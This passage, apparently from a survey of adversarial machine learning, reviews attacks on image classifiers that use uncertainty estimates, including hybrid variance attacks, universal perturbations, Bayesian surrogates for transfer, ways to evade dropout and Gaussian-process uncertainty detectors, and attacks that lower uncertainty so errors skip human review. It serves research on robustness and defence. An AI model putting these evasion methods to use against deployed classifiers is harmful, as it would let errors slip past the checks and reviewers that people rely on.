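| One step, loss | 47.34 / 46.81 | 59.40 / 59.28 | 70.83 / 72.42 |
| One step, variance | 47.80 / 47.29 | 62.73 / 62.89 | 69.76 / 71.52 |
| BIM-A, loss | 82.59 / 82.56 | 82.86 / 82.96 | 88.06 / 89.44 |
| BIM-A, variance | 75.68 / 76.09 | 84.71 / 84.83 | 85.57 / 86.77 |
| BIM-B, variance | 65.13 / 65.43 | 71.60 / 71.71 | 81.05 / 82.98 |
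| BIM-A, hybrid | 85.40 / 85.14 | 89.92 / 90.13 | 90.03 / 91.06 |

The two sets of figures differ by less than two percentage points and rank the attacks in the same order. The largest differences are on CIFAR-10, where the preprint used only about 54% of the test images and the network's accuracy was slightly different (88.78% in the preprint, 89.07% in the article). The article's abstract still gives the preprint's 82.59% for the loss attack on MNIST, but its table gives 82.56%.

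Following variance alone instead of the loss gave mixed results in the preprint. The iterative variance attack did worse than the loss attack by 6.9 points on MNIST and 2.5 on CIFAR-10, but better by 1.9 on FashionMNIST. The one-step attacks compare the two directions most cleanly, because both move every pixel by exactly ε, and they performed almost equally on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The hybrid attack did best on every dataset, beating the loss attack by 2.8, 7.1 and 2.0 points.

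### How much stronger the hybrid attack is

The gains are too large to be due to chance in the selection of test images. It is less clear that uncertainty causes them, because the hybrid attack also differs from the loss attack in other ways.

The hybrid moves a pixel by 2α where the two signs agree and leaves it unchanged where they disagree. For the handwritten 7, 88% of the pixels would therefore move twice as far in the first step as under the loss attack.

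Tuna and colleagues cite the hybrid's speed as evidence of its strength. In the preprint, both the loss attack and the variance attack took four steps to turn a particular 6 into a 4, and the hybrid took two. The doubled step could account for all of this. In the article, the same digit took 11 steps with the loss attack, 13 with the variance attack and 6 with the hybrid, which is again about half. (The article's stated limit for MNIST is ten steps, so this example must have used other settings.)

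A larger step doesn't fully explain the higher success rates, because ten steps of 0.2ε are enough for the loss attack to move any pixel to the edge of the budget, which is the same for every attack. But larger steps can change where an attack ends up, and the success table doesn't include the natural control, a loss attack with a step of 2α.

The hybrid also takes far more computation than the loss attack. Each step needs 50 forward and backward passes for the variance and one of each for the loss, so ten steps take 510 of each, compared with ten for the loss attack. With the same computation, an attacker could run the loss attack from 51 random starting points and keep any attempt that succeeds, as is often done with PGD. Another useful control would be to average the loss gradient over 50 dropout passes. If that attack matched the hybrid, the benefit would come from the sampling and the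 variance would be unnecessary.

The models and baselines were also modest. The MNIST network had four convolutional layers with 10 or 20 filters each, and the CIFAR-10 network was an 11-layer VGG with only its final layers retrained. The preprint describes the Carlini-Wagner attack, PGD and DeepFool, but its table of success rates compares the new attacks only with FGSM and BIM. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the CIFAR-10 perturbation budget is a fifth of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so saving the altered image in that format would round the change away.

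Tuna and colleagues say they aimed to show that attackers can craft adversarial examples using quantities other than the loss, not to produce the most powerful attack. Their results support that narrower claim.

The preprint doesn't run a detector on its own examples, although the attack raises the same score that Feinman and colleagues used for detection. The basic and hybrid versions stop as soon as the label changes, often while the variance is high, so a variance threshold would probably catch many of their successes. The second version should be harder to catch because it lowers the variance again, but it fails more often. The article ends by suggesting that a defender could restore a suspect input by lowering its uncertainty, an idea that later became a defence.

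### One perturbation for every image

A universal perturbation is a single change, δ, that an attacker adds to every image to try to change the label the network gives most of them. The attacker computes it once, so attacking a new image takes no further optimisation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found such perturbations by applying DeepFool repeatedly to sample images. Later methods need the network but no images.

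The usual starting point for these data-free methods is GD-UAP, which Mopuri, Ganeshan and Radhakrishnan published in 2018. It looks for a perturbation that makes the network's neurons respond as strongly as possible. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) gives its loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{v}\sum_{i}\log\|A_i(v+\delta)\|_2$$

where $A_i$ is the activation of layer $i$ and $v$ is random noise that stands in for a real image. Minimising this loss makes the activations large, which interferes with the features the network needs for a correct prediction.

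Liu, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Prior Driven Uncertainty Approximation*, add dropout to this idea. They feed the perturbation itself into the network, run it $T = 10$ times with each neuron dropped with probability 0.1, and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_e(\delta) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log\big(\|A_{ij}(\delta)\|_2\; m_{ij}^{t}\big)$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the output of neuron $j$ in layer $i$, and $m_{ij}^t$ is 0 if run $t$ drops that neuron and 1 otherwise. (The logarithm of 0 is undefined, so in practice a program has to leave the dropped neurons out.)

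Liu and colleagues call this quantity virtual epistemic uncertainty because they consider a network more uncertain when more of its neurons are active. This is looser than the usual meaning, since the loss depends on how strongly neurons respond and not on whether the runs disagree. A perturbation that made every run predict the same class with full confidence could still score well. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) uses the word just as loosely when it describes GD-UAP itself as relying on uncertainty.

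The method also uses texture, because networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on it to recognise objects. Liu and colleagues start the perturbation from an image of repeated circles instead of random noise, and add a penalty that keeps the perturbation's texture close to that of the starting image. They call this the aleatoric part, although it has little to do with noise in the data.

### What the uncertainty term contributes

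Liu and colleagues tested each ingredient on six ImageNet networks with a perturbation budget of 10 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The table gives the fooling rate, the percentage of images whose predicted label changes.

| Network | GD-UAP | Texture image alone | Dropout term | GD-UAP with texture | Dropout term with texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 85.96 | 46.40 | 87.75 | 86.53 | 90.10 |
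| GoogLeNet | 51.61 | 40.66 | 61.41 | 58.37 | 67.12 |
| VGG-16 | 45.47 | 43.69 | 48.46 | 51.63 | 53.09 |
| VGG-19 | 40.68 | 43.56 | 41.66 | 46.83 | 48.95 |
| ResNet-50 | 35.59 | 22.96 | 38.87 | 63.71 | 65.84 |
| ResNet-150 | 28.87 | 24.12 | 32.87 | 50.35 | 53.51 |

The dropout term raised the fooling rate on every network, by an average of 3.8 percentage points without the texture and 3.5 with it. The texture raised GD-UAP's rate by 11.5 points on average, and by 28 on ResNet-50. The paper's text gives relative gains, which make the dropout term look more important. For example, the 14.99% improvement reported for GoogLeNet is a rise of 8.75 points.

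Even the smaller gain may not come from sampling. Liu and colleagues got broadly similar results on VGG-16 when they replaced repeated dropout with ordinary dropout or removed dropout entirely. The optimiser mattered much more. It filters each gradient to strengthen smooth, low-frequency patterns, and replacing the filter with plain $L_2$ normalisation cut the fooling rate on ResNet-50 from 65.84% to 27.80%.

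Access to real images remained a large advantage. Liu and colleagues also trained perturbations on random data with roughly the same numerical range as photographs, which raised their method's rate on VGG-16 to 70.69%. The older DeepFool-based method, which uses real images, reached 77.82%. The gap in their table is wider on ResNets, with 63.50% against 81.39% on ResNet-50 and 46.39% against 84.10% on ResNet-150, although they describe the two methods as similar on these networks.

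A universal perturbation can also work on networks the attacker never saw. One computed on VGG-16 changed 33.61% of ResNet-50's labels and 39.05% of GoogLeNet's, compared with 27.70% and 34.13% for GD-UAP. Using the dropout term without the texture changed 29.09% and 35.52%, so the texture again accounted for most of the gain.

### Uncertainty about the target's weights

An input that fools a surrogate model may not fool the target. *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) treats this as a problem of uncertainty about the target's weights.

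They begin with an attacker who knows the target's architecture and training data. The final weights still depend on the random starting weights and the random order of the training examples, so from the attacker's point of view they are a random variable. Gubri and colleagues argue that its distribution is close to the Bayesian posterior, $p(\theta \mid D)$. They cite evidence that the functions ordinary training tends to find are also those with high posterior probability, but acknowledge that nobody has proved the connection. If it holds, the best perturbation is the one that makes the true class least probable on average over the posterior:

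$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta\mid D)}\; p(y \mid x+\delta, \theta)$$

Suppose an attacker has three plausible target networks. Perturbation A lowers the probability of the true class to 0.01 on the first network but leaves it at 0.8 on the other two, for an average of 0.54. Perturbation B lowers it to 0.3 on all three. An attacker who has only the first network would choose A, while one who averages over all three would choose B, which is more likely to fool a fourth network.

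This attack uses uncertainty differently from the variance attack. The attacker never computes an uncertainty score, and works to remove the sampled networks' disagreement about whether the true class is right. The networks may still disagree about which wrong class to choose. The published success rates count only changed labels, so they don't measure how uncertain the target was.

### Sampling many surrogates from one training run

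Training many surrogates separately takes a lot of computation. Gubri and colleagues instead collect them during one long training run with cyclical stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (cSGLD). Each cycle begins with a high learning rate, which moves the weights to a new region. The learning rate then falls, and the method adds noise to the updates and saves several sets of weights. The surrogates therefore come from several solutions and from the area around each one.

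The attack is BIM, except that each step computes the gradient on a different saved network. The number of passes is therefore the same as with one surrogate.

In one experiment, Gubri and colleagues chose five architectures for ImageNet, held one out as the target and attacked the other four together. They compared one cSGLD run per architecture with one ordinary network per architecture, trained for just as long. The table gives the percentage of maximum-norm attacks that fooled the target.

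| Target | Ordinary surrogates | cSGLD surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69.65 | 92.21 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 69.01 | 89.83 |
| DenseNet-121 | 61.00 | 90.86 |
| MNASNet | 82.25 | 95.85 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 49.71 | 79.40 |

The argument about the posterior doesn't strictly apply here, because weights sampled for one architecture give no direct information about the weights of another. Gubri and colleagues infer that the directions that fool different architectures partly overlap.

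When the target's architecture was known, an attacker needed 4.3 separately trained networks to match cSGLD against ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with BIM and the maximum norm, which took 2.5 times as much training computation. On CIFAR-10 the number was 3.8. cSGLD therefore saves computation, but an attacker with more computation available can do better by training more networks. In the held-out experiment on CIFAR-10, four ordinary networks per architecture beat cSGLD on all five targets under the maximum norm, after four times as much training.

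Some of cSGLD's largest advantages in the paper came under the $L_2$ norm, where even 15 ordinary networks couldn't match it in several tests on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Gubri and colleagues suggest that the gradients of the ordinary surrogates often vanished, which would weaken an attack regardless of how well it transfers.

### Adding noise to a surrogate's weights

*Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler distribution. The attacker samples new weights from a normal distribution, $\mathcal{N}(\hat w, \sigma^2 I)$, centered on the weights $\hat w$ of a trained network, and can draw as many new networks as needed at every step.

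Sampling the surrogate's weights helps attacks transfer to other networks, even without further training. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 4/255 and a ResNet-18 surrogate, BIM fooled six other networks 43.1% of the time on average. Sampling the weights raised this to 57.4%.

Random changes to the weights can produce poor classifiers, which make poor surrogates. Li and colleagues therefore fine-tune the network so that its loss stays low even when the weights move in the worst direction:

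$$\min_{\hat w}\;\max_{\Delta w}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(\hat w+\Delta w,\, x_i,\, y_i)$$

The inner maximum is taken only over changes $\Delta w$ that are reasonably probable under the normal distribution. To a first approximation, the worst change lies along the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, so the method doesn't have to search for it. Fine-tuning raised the average success rate to 79.0%. Fitting the spread of the distribution to weights recorded during fine-tuning (a method called SWAG) raised it further, to 83.4%.

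This method is only loosely Bayesian. Li and colleagues set σ by hand, and in their first experiment they looked for the value that made attacks transfer best. They justify spreading the noise equally in all directions by saying that the distribution of targets is unknown. Fine-tuning added more (21.6 points) than the initial sampling did (14.3). The results are good evidence that varied surrogates help an attacker, but weaker evidence that a more accurate posterior helps.

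On ImageNet, with ε = 8/255 and a ResNet-50 surrogate, the full method fooled ten other networks 91.3% of the time on average, compared with 27.7% for BIM. LGV, which collects surrogates while fine-tuning at a high learning rate, was the best earlier method in the comparison, at 72.3%. Li and colleagues also repeated one of Gubri and colleagues' tests, with a ResNet-50 surrogate and ε = 4/255. Their attack succeeded 80.3% of the time on DenseNet-121, compared with 61.5% for cSGLD, and 61.2% of the time on EfficientNet-B0, compared with 31.1% for cSGLD.

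### Transfer to transformers and defended networks

All those targets were convolutional networks, like the surrogate. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of the work, also attacks transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The extended attack adds random noise to the input as well as to the weights. Each step averages the loss over five sampled networks and five noisy copies of the image, so it requires 25 gradients, whereas BIM requires one. The surrogate is again a ResNet-50, and ε is 8/255.

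| Target | BIM | Sampled weights | Sampled weights and inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 (convolutional) | 44.40 | 98.82 | 99.66 |
| ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) | 15.16 | 52.82 | 64.28 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 6.50 | 24.04 | 58.20 |
| DeiT-B (transformer) | 5.68 | 17.88 | 51.66 |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 8.24 | 24.84 | 49.26 |
| Average of all ten targets | 20.47 | 56.06 | 75.20 |

Sampling only the weights had limited success against most transformers. Adding input noise more than doubled the success rate on ViT-B and DeiT-B, which suggests that varying the weights of one architecture is a poor approximation of a very different architecture. Combining the new method with an older technique, random resizing and padding of the image, raised the average success rate over all ten targets to 78.73%.

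Results on defended networks varied widely with the defence. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. On a ResNet-50 with this defence, adding input noise to the attack raised its success rate from 26.76% to 85.04%, probably because the attacker was now optimising over the same kind of noise. On five adversarially trained networks, the average success rate rose only from 11.12% to 13.33%. Gubri and colleagues had suggested that adversarial training might lead to weights unlike those of ordinary training. If so, an attacker who samples around an ordinary network is averaging over networks that do not resemble the adversarially trained targets.

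## Attacks that keep uncertainty low to escape detection

An attacker facing an uncertainty detector needs an input that the network mislabels, that differs little from the original, and that looks no more uncertain than a clean input. With $U$ for the uncertainty score, the problem is

$$\min_{\delta}\;\|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \text{ gets a wrong label and } U(x+\delta)\le u$$

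An attacker who knows the detector's threshold can use it as the limit $u$. Otherwise, the attacker can use the original image's uncertainty, $U(x)$, because a detector that accepts the original will also accept any image with equal or lower uncertainty. PGD often keeps uncertainty low as a side effect of pushing inputs far past the decision boundary, while other attacks are designed to keep it low.

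### The 2017 attack on dropout variance

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors, including Feinman and colleagues' dropout detector. They ran the network 30 times with dropout on, and their score $U$ was the softmax variance multiplied by the number of classes. On MNIST, a threshold of 0.02 caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA examples with a false positive rate below 1%. If 29 runs give one class a probability of 1 and the other run gives a different class a probability of 1, $U$ is 0.064, which is above the threshold, so an attacker needs the runs to agree almost completely.

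They then ran their own attack on the network without accounting for the detector, which caught 75% of the resulting images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. This attack tends to leave images just past the decision boundary, where thinned networks are likely to disagree.

Their first adapted attack gave the network an extra class, "adversarial", with the score

$$G_{N+1}(x) = \big(1+U(x)-\tau\big)\,\max_i Z(x)_i$$

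where $N$ is the number of real classes, $Z(x)_i$ are the logits and τ is the detector's threshold. If $U$ exceeds τ, the extra class gets the highest score (provided the largest logit is positive). An attack that makes the target class win therefore has to bring $U$ below τ as well. The same construction had defeated detectors that were themselves neural networks, but here the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples.

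The constant $c$, which weights the loss against the size of the change, works best when it is close to the inverse of the loss gradient's size. Logits change fairly steadily as the input moves, but the probabilities used to compute $U$ do not. In a two-class model, the slope of the probability with respect to the score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.20 at a score of 1 and 0.000045 at a score of 10, so no single constant suits both scores.

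The attack that worked leaves $U$ out of the objective and sums the ordinary attack loss over $K$ fixed thinned networks:

$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K}\max\big(\max_{i\ne t}Z_j(x')_i - Z_j(x')_t,\; -\kappa\big)$$

Every term uses logits, so the gradients stay well behaved. The variance is low if the target class $t$ wins by a large margin on every sampled network. In a two-class problem, a logit lead of at least 1.5 on every network keeps the probability of $t$ between 0.82 and 1, so $U$ can't exceed 0.017. Agreement on the label alone doesn't guarantee low variance. If two networks give $t$ probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99, both choose it, but $U$ is 0.115.

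This attack fooled the dropout defence 98% of the time.

### How much larger the change had to be

On MNIST, the average $L_2$ change rose from 2.05 for an undefended network to 3.68, which is close to what people can notice. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, and remained invisible.

Carlini and Wagner explain the fivefold increase by comparing the attack to one that must transfer between networks. The attacker doesn't know which units the defender's next run will switch off, so the image has to fool networks the attacker hasn't seen. On CIFAR-10, examples that transfer between separately trained networks need changes about four times as large as examples that don't, which accounts for most of the increase.

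The detector adds little difficulty for an attacker who already has to work through a surrogate. On MNIST, images made on one dropout network fooled another, trained on different data, 90% of the time. This rose to 98% when the average change to the images was increased to 4.23. In a separate experiment, a transfer attack on an undefended MNIST network needed a change of 5.1 to reach 98%. The set-ups differed, but the comparison gives no sign that the detector makes transfer harder.

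Carlini and Wagner called dropout the only one of the ten defences that was not completely broken, and considered randomisation the most promising direction for future work.

Carlini and Wagner also attacked feature density, the other score proposed by Feinman and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, the density score failed even against an attacker unaware of it, because 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density than the originals. Feinman and colleagues had found the opposite, although they used the $L_0$ version of the attack and a different network. On MNIST, an adapted attack evaded the density score with an average change of 3.81. Carlini and Wagner treated variance and density as separate detectors and did not attack the classifier that combines them. The combination could be harder to evade, because an image that passes one test may still fail the other.

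### High confidence and low uncertainty on a Gaussian process

Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, made low uncertainty an explicit constraint. Grosse's earlier tests of a Gaussian process detector had not included attackers who knew its rule. The new problem was

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{confidence}(x+\delta) > 0.95,\quad \mathrm{uncertainty}(x+\delta)\le \mathrm{uncertainty}(x)$$

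Confidence here is the probability of the wrong class in a two-class problem. The paper calls the solutions high-confidence, low-uncertainty (HCLU) examples.

Solving this directly on a Bayesian neural network is hard because its uncertainty changes abruptly from one input to the next. Grosse and colleagues solved it on a Gaussian process classifier, whose outputs are smoother, and then tested the resulting adversarial examples on Bayesian neural networks. They used only 750 training samples and five small tasks because Gaussian processes scale poorly. The tasks were filtering spam and distinguishing the digits 1 from 9, the digits 3 from 8, trousers from ankle boots, and sandals from sneakers.

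The attack always fooled the Gaussian process, although the confidence was often just short of the target, at about 0.948. Keeping uncertainty low required very little extra change to the inputs. When Grosse and colleagues removed the uncertainty constraint and kept only the confidence requirement, the average change per feature stayed at 0.053 for the digits 1 and 9, and fell from 0.030 to 0.029 for 3 and 8. The largest relative difference they report was on spam, where it fell from 0.008 to 0.006.

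The Bayesian networks were usually more uncertain when they were wrong than when they were right, both on clean data and on examples that a Carlini-Wagner attack had produced on an ordinary network. HCLU examples reversed this pattern. The networks often misclassified them with high confidence and low uncertainty, and had low confidence in some that they classified correctly. A rule that rejects uncertain inputs would therefore tend to keep the errors and discard correct predictions. The attacker did not need the Bayesian networks' weights.

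Grosse and colleagues conclude that such measures can't serve as a defence, but five small tasks don't support so general a claim. The paper shows the uncertainties as histograms and doesn't report what share of examples would pass a given threshold. The comparison with the Carlini-Wagner attack is also uneven. That attack used κ = 0.7, which in a two-class problem requires a probability of only about 67%, while the HCLU examples were generated with a target of 95%. Part of the difference between the attacks' results may come from this gap in confidence.

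### Two stages against Bayesian networks

Feng and colleagues took the idea to standard datasets and larger networks with an attack they call PGD+. It has two stages:

1. For 40 steps, raise the loss against the label that the network gave the original image. The attacker does not need the true label.
2. For another 40 steps, lower the predictive entropy while staying within the budget around the original image.

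The second stage does nothing to keep the label wrong, so it relies on the image already being far enough past the decision boundary, as does Tuna and colleagues' attack that lowers the variance after the label flips. Feng and colleagues found that the two stages worked better than optimizing either the loss alone for 80 steps or a weighted sum of loss and uncertainty.

The table gives the average accuracy after rejecting the most uncertain images, for ordinary PGD and then for PGD+. Random rejection scores 50.

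| Data and budget | HMC | MC dropout | Bayes by Backprop | Function-space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 63.2 → 60.2 | 24.6 → 27.3 | 35.3 → 20.3 | 38.8 → 17.5 |
| FashionMNIST, ε = 0.1 | 47.7 → 41.3 | 31.9 → 28.9 | 30.7 → 24.9 | 30.9 → 24.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | – | 22.9 → 19.7 | 19.8 → 19.9 | 20.8 → 20.1 |

Targeting the uncertainty made the largest difference for the function-space network on MNIST. It made little difference on CIFAR-10, because ordinary PGD had already pushed predictive uncertainty on the attacked images below that on the clean ones.

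The paper's text says that every method fails under attack, but HMC on MNIST did better than random rejection even when the attack targeted its uncertainty.

Feng and colleagues also attacked Smith and Gal's cats-and-dogs network. The network's gradients shrank during a 40-step attack, so the researchers first attacked it with dropout off and then lowered its uncertainty with dropout on. The network's accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector failed.

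### Robust accuracy that came from faulty attacks

A Bayesian network that resisted attack would have less need of a detector. Carbone and colleagues (2020) and Bortolussi and colleagues (2022) reported such resistance. Feng and colleagues later corrected the published code and remeasured accuracy on attacked MNIST digits.

| Network | FGSM, reported | FGSM, corrected | PGD, reported | PGD, corrected |
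|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 96.0% | 11.6% | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Bayes by Backprop | 93.6% | 51.5% | 93.8% | 0.1% |

The original attacks applied softmax twice, and very large logits caused numerical overflow that set many gradients to zero. The attacks also averaged the gradients of the sampled networks' separate losses, whereas Feng and colleagues recommend using the gradient of the loss of the average prediction.

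A small example shows why the order matters. Suppose three sampled networks in a two-class problem give the true class probabilities of 0.000001, 0.9 and 0.9. Their average loss is 4.68, but the average probability is 0.6, so the combined prediction is still correct. If all three instead give it 0.3, the average loss is only 1.20 and the prediction is wrong. An attacker who maximises the average loss prefers the first outcome, even though the networks' strong disagreement makes the attack easier to detect. Carlini and Wagner's summed loss largely avoids this problem because each network's term stops falling once the target class leads by κ on that network.

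Feng and colleagues found no meaningful difference in accuracy between Bayesian and ordinary networks under PGD attacks. They do not dispute Carbone and colleagues' theoretical argument, which concerns the limit of infinite data.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Breaking one detector doesn't show whether the next will do better. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a general reason to doubt very strong claims about detectors. It proves that a robust detector can be used to build a robust classifier, though a very slow one.

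He defines a detector to include the classifier it protects. The detector is robust on an image $x$ at distance ε if it accepts $x$ with the correct label and either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of $x$. The first requirement rules out a detector that rejects everything.

Now suppose an attacker changes $x$ by at most ε/2, giving $\hat x$. The new classifier runs the detector on $\hat x$ and uses its label if it accepts. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and uses that label. The answer is always correct, for these reasons:

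1. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, the label is right, because $\hat x$ is within ε of $x$.
2. If it rejects $\hat x$, the search can't come up empty, because $x$ itself is within ε/2 of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts it.
3. The search may find some other input, $x'$. By the triangle inequality, the distance from $x$ to $x'$ is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.
4. The detector is robust at distance ε, so if it accepts $x'$, it gives $x'$ the same correct label as $x$.

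The argument works for any distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, including the $L_2$ and maximum norms. It is modeled on the standard result that an error-correcting code able to detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The classifier is impractical because nobody can efficiently search every image within a given distance, but it needs no more training data than the detector did.

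Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects any input that has a differently classified input within ε/2. It is also slow, and it rejects or misclassifies clean images on which the classifier is not robust.

### What strong detection results would imply

Robust detection could still be possible under the theorem. Most researchers assume that robust classifiers can exist, since people recognise slightly altered images without difficulty. But it would be surprising to get one from existing data just by computing for longer at test time. Tramèr argues that data seems to be the bottleneck. Adversarial training can reach 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images but does much worse on new ones. If a detector's claimed robustness implies a far more robust classifier than anyone has achieved, the detector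 is therefore either a major breakthrough or less robust than it appeared in tests.

To apply this to published results, Tramèr adds up a detector's false positive rate, its false negative rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate, then subtracts the total from 100% to get a lower bound on robust accuracy. One CIFAR-10 detector had rates of 20%, 19% and 5% against adaptive attacks with an $L_2$ budget of 4, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The best classifier he knew of reached 10% at half that budget.

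Twelve of the 14 detectors he examined implied a classifier much better than the best available. Feinman and colleagues' detector had one of the smaller gaps, implying at least 43% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the best classifier reached 36%.

Most tests of the detectors had used fixed attacks, and Tramèr treats their results as estimates of worst-case performance. His comparison casts doubt on whether those results would hold against every attack within the budget. It does not show that the detectors fail against attackers who are unaware of them, and some of the tests measured only performance against such attackers.

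Certified defences, whose accuracy is mathematically proven, fit the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier reached 39% accuracy at a budget of 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. By that measure, being able to reject inputs roughly doubles the budget a defender can withstand, which is useful but much less than many detection papers imply.

### The reply that evasion is expensive

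Defenders can accept these results and still argue that a detector is useful because it forces attackers to make larger changes, use more computation or obtain more access. The theorem doesn't cover how hard it is to find the inputs a detector misses, so it doesn't settle that argument.

The fivefold increase on CIFAR-10 is the best evidence for this reply, but it matters only if the larger change exceeds the attacker's limit. Researchers commonly limit the change to each value in a CIFAR-10 image to 8/255, which allows an $L_2$ change of up to 1.74 across the image's 3,072 values. Carlini and Wagner's average of 1.1 is well below that. Some changes of that size would still exceed 8/255 at individual values, but the comparison suggests that the usual limits are loose enough to allow evasion.

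The amount of computation required is a weaker obstacle. PGD+ takes 80 steps and samples 10 networks at each step, which adds up to 800 forward and backward passes per image. That could matter to someone attacking millions of images, but hardly to someone who only needs to attack one image.

Keeping the network's weights secret helps the defender, but hiding only the detector achieves little, because ordinary PGD, which ignores the detector, made most of the approximate Bayesian networks more certain of attacked images than of clean ones. Attacks can still evade detection when the weights are secret, as the transfer results on MNIST and the Gaussian process examples show.

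### Adaptive tests from 2026

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, attacked several detectors by targeting the scores that the detectors use. One detector flags images with a low maximum class probability, one uses energy (a score computed from all the logits), and two use the network's internal activations. They compared these detectors with a new one that uses a second network, the verifier, trained on adaptive attacks. The new detector flags an image if the verifier gives a low probability to the class the main network chose.

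The verifier did much better than the other detectors against maximum-norm attacks but still missed many adversarial examples. The table shows how often attacks evaded it when thresholds were set to reject about 5% of clean images. PGD had a maximum-norm budget of 8/255, and the Carlini-Wagner attack had an $L_2$ budget of 3.

| Data | AUC, PGD | Got past, PGD | Got past, Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
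| CIFAR-10 | 0.79 | 57% | 96% |
| SVHN | 0.81 | 57% | 95% |
| STL-10 | 0.80 | 51% | 38% |

The verifier was trained only on PGD, which probably explains its poor results against the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The attack did worse on STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes, possibly because the images are larger and the same $L_2$ budget is spread over more pixels. Starting from AutoAttack images and refining them against the verifier gave almost the same results as PGD, so the PGD figures are probably not the result of poor optimisation.

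These results are also plausible by Tramèr's check. On CIFAR-10, the main network's error rate was 7.0%, the false positive rate 5.6% and the miss rate 57.2%, which leaves a robust accuracy of about 30% at 8/255. Tramèr reports that the best classifier in 2021 had a robust accuracy of about 79% at 4/255, so the verifier's result does not imply a breakthrough in robust classification.

Two other tests from 2026 favour the defender. Zhou and colleagues found that their batch test, USAD, kept most of its power against an attacker who knew about it. *AdROD* (2026) defends the object detectors of self-driving cars by generating varied sets of model weights and using a selection rule that accounts for uncertainty. The attacker uses a printed patch to hide an object, and also tries to make the generated models respond alike so that the rule has no disagreement to use. The paper reports that these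 two aims conflict and impede the attack across a range of settings, with the weimportance given to agreement varied from 0 to 100.

In both tests, the defence's own developers designed the attack, which appears to have tried to cause an error and keep uncertainty low at the same time. Feng and colleagues found that combining these aims in a weighted sum was weaker than causing the error first and then lowering the uncertainty. Until someone tries the two-stage attack on these defences, the apparent conflict between the aims could be due to a weak attack.

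An attack can also evade detection without becoming less successful, at least against detectors that measure distance between features. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies images that have been changed a great deal but that the model still gives their original label. On CIFAR-10, a feature-distance detector caught all of these images when the attacker ignored it. When the attacker adapted to the detector, it caught none, and the attack neither lost success nor needed larger changes. The attacker did not need the detector's parameters, since the same images also evaded a second detector fitted to separate data. The changes were already large, with an $L_2$ size of about 12, so this attacker had far more freedom to alter the images than one who must keep the changes invisible.

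## Attacks that change the uncertainty and leave the label alone

People and programs often use an uncertainty score to decide which predictions to accept and which to check. An attacker who can alter that score may not need to change any prediction. Raising the uncertainty of correct predictions gives reviewers unnecessary work or makes the system abstain. Lowering uncertainty can get existing errors, and predictions on inputs unlike the training data, accepted without a check.

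### A system that refers 5% of cases to a person

Suppose a classifier handles 1,000 cases a day and gets 950 right. The system refers the 50 least certain cases to a person, who finds 30 errors among them. It accepts the other 950 cases automatically, including the remaining 20 errors.

The effect of an attack depends on the referral rule. A threshold rule refers every case whose uncertainty exceeds a fixed value, while a quota rule always refers the 50 least certain cases.

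| Attack | Rule | Cases referred | Errors accepted | Error rate among accepted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either | 50 | 20 | 2.1% |
| Lower the uncertainty of the 30 referred errors | Threshold | 20 | 50 | 5.1% |
| Raise the uncertainty of 200 correct cases | Threshold | 250 | 20 | 2.7% |
| Raise 50 correct cases above all the others | Quota | 50 | 50 | 5.3% |

The classifier's overall accuracy is 95% in every row. Under the quota rule, the attacker gets all 50 errors accepted without changing any of the misclassified inputs. A company could detect these attacks by tracking the number of referrals or auditing some of the accepted cases, but not by monitoring overall accuracy alone.

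*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of an attacker raising the uncertainty of tumour predictions, which makes doctors spend time on cases that don't need it. In its other example, the attacker lowers the uncertainty of a crowd-counting system, which can lead police to trust a count that bad lighting has made too low.

### Lowering confidence in right answers and raising it in wrong ones

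Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, designed an attack that does both. If κ is the network's confidence in its predicted class, the attack on confidence estimation (ACE) computes

$$x' = x \mp \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \kappa(x))$$

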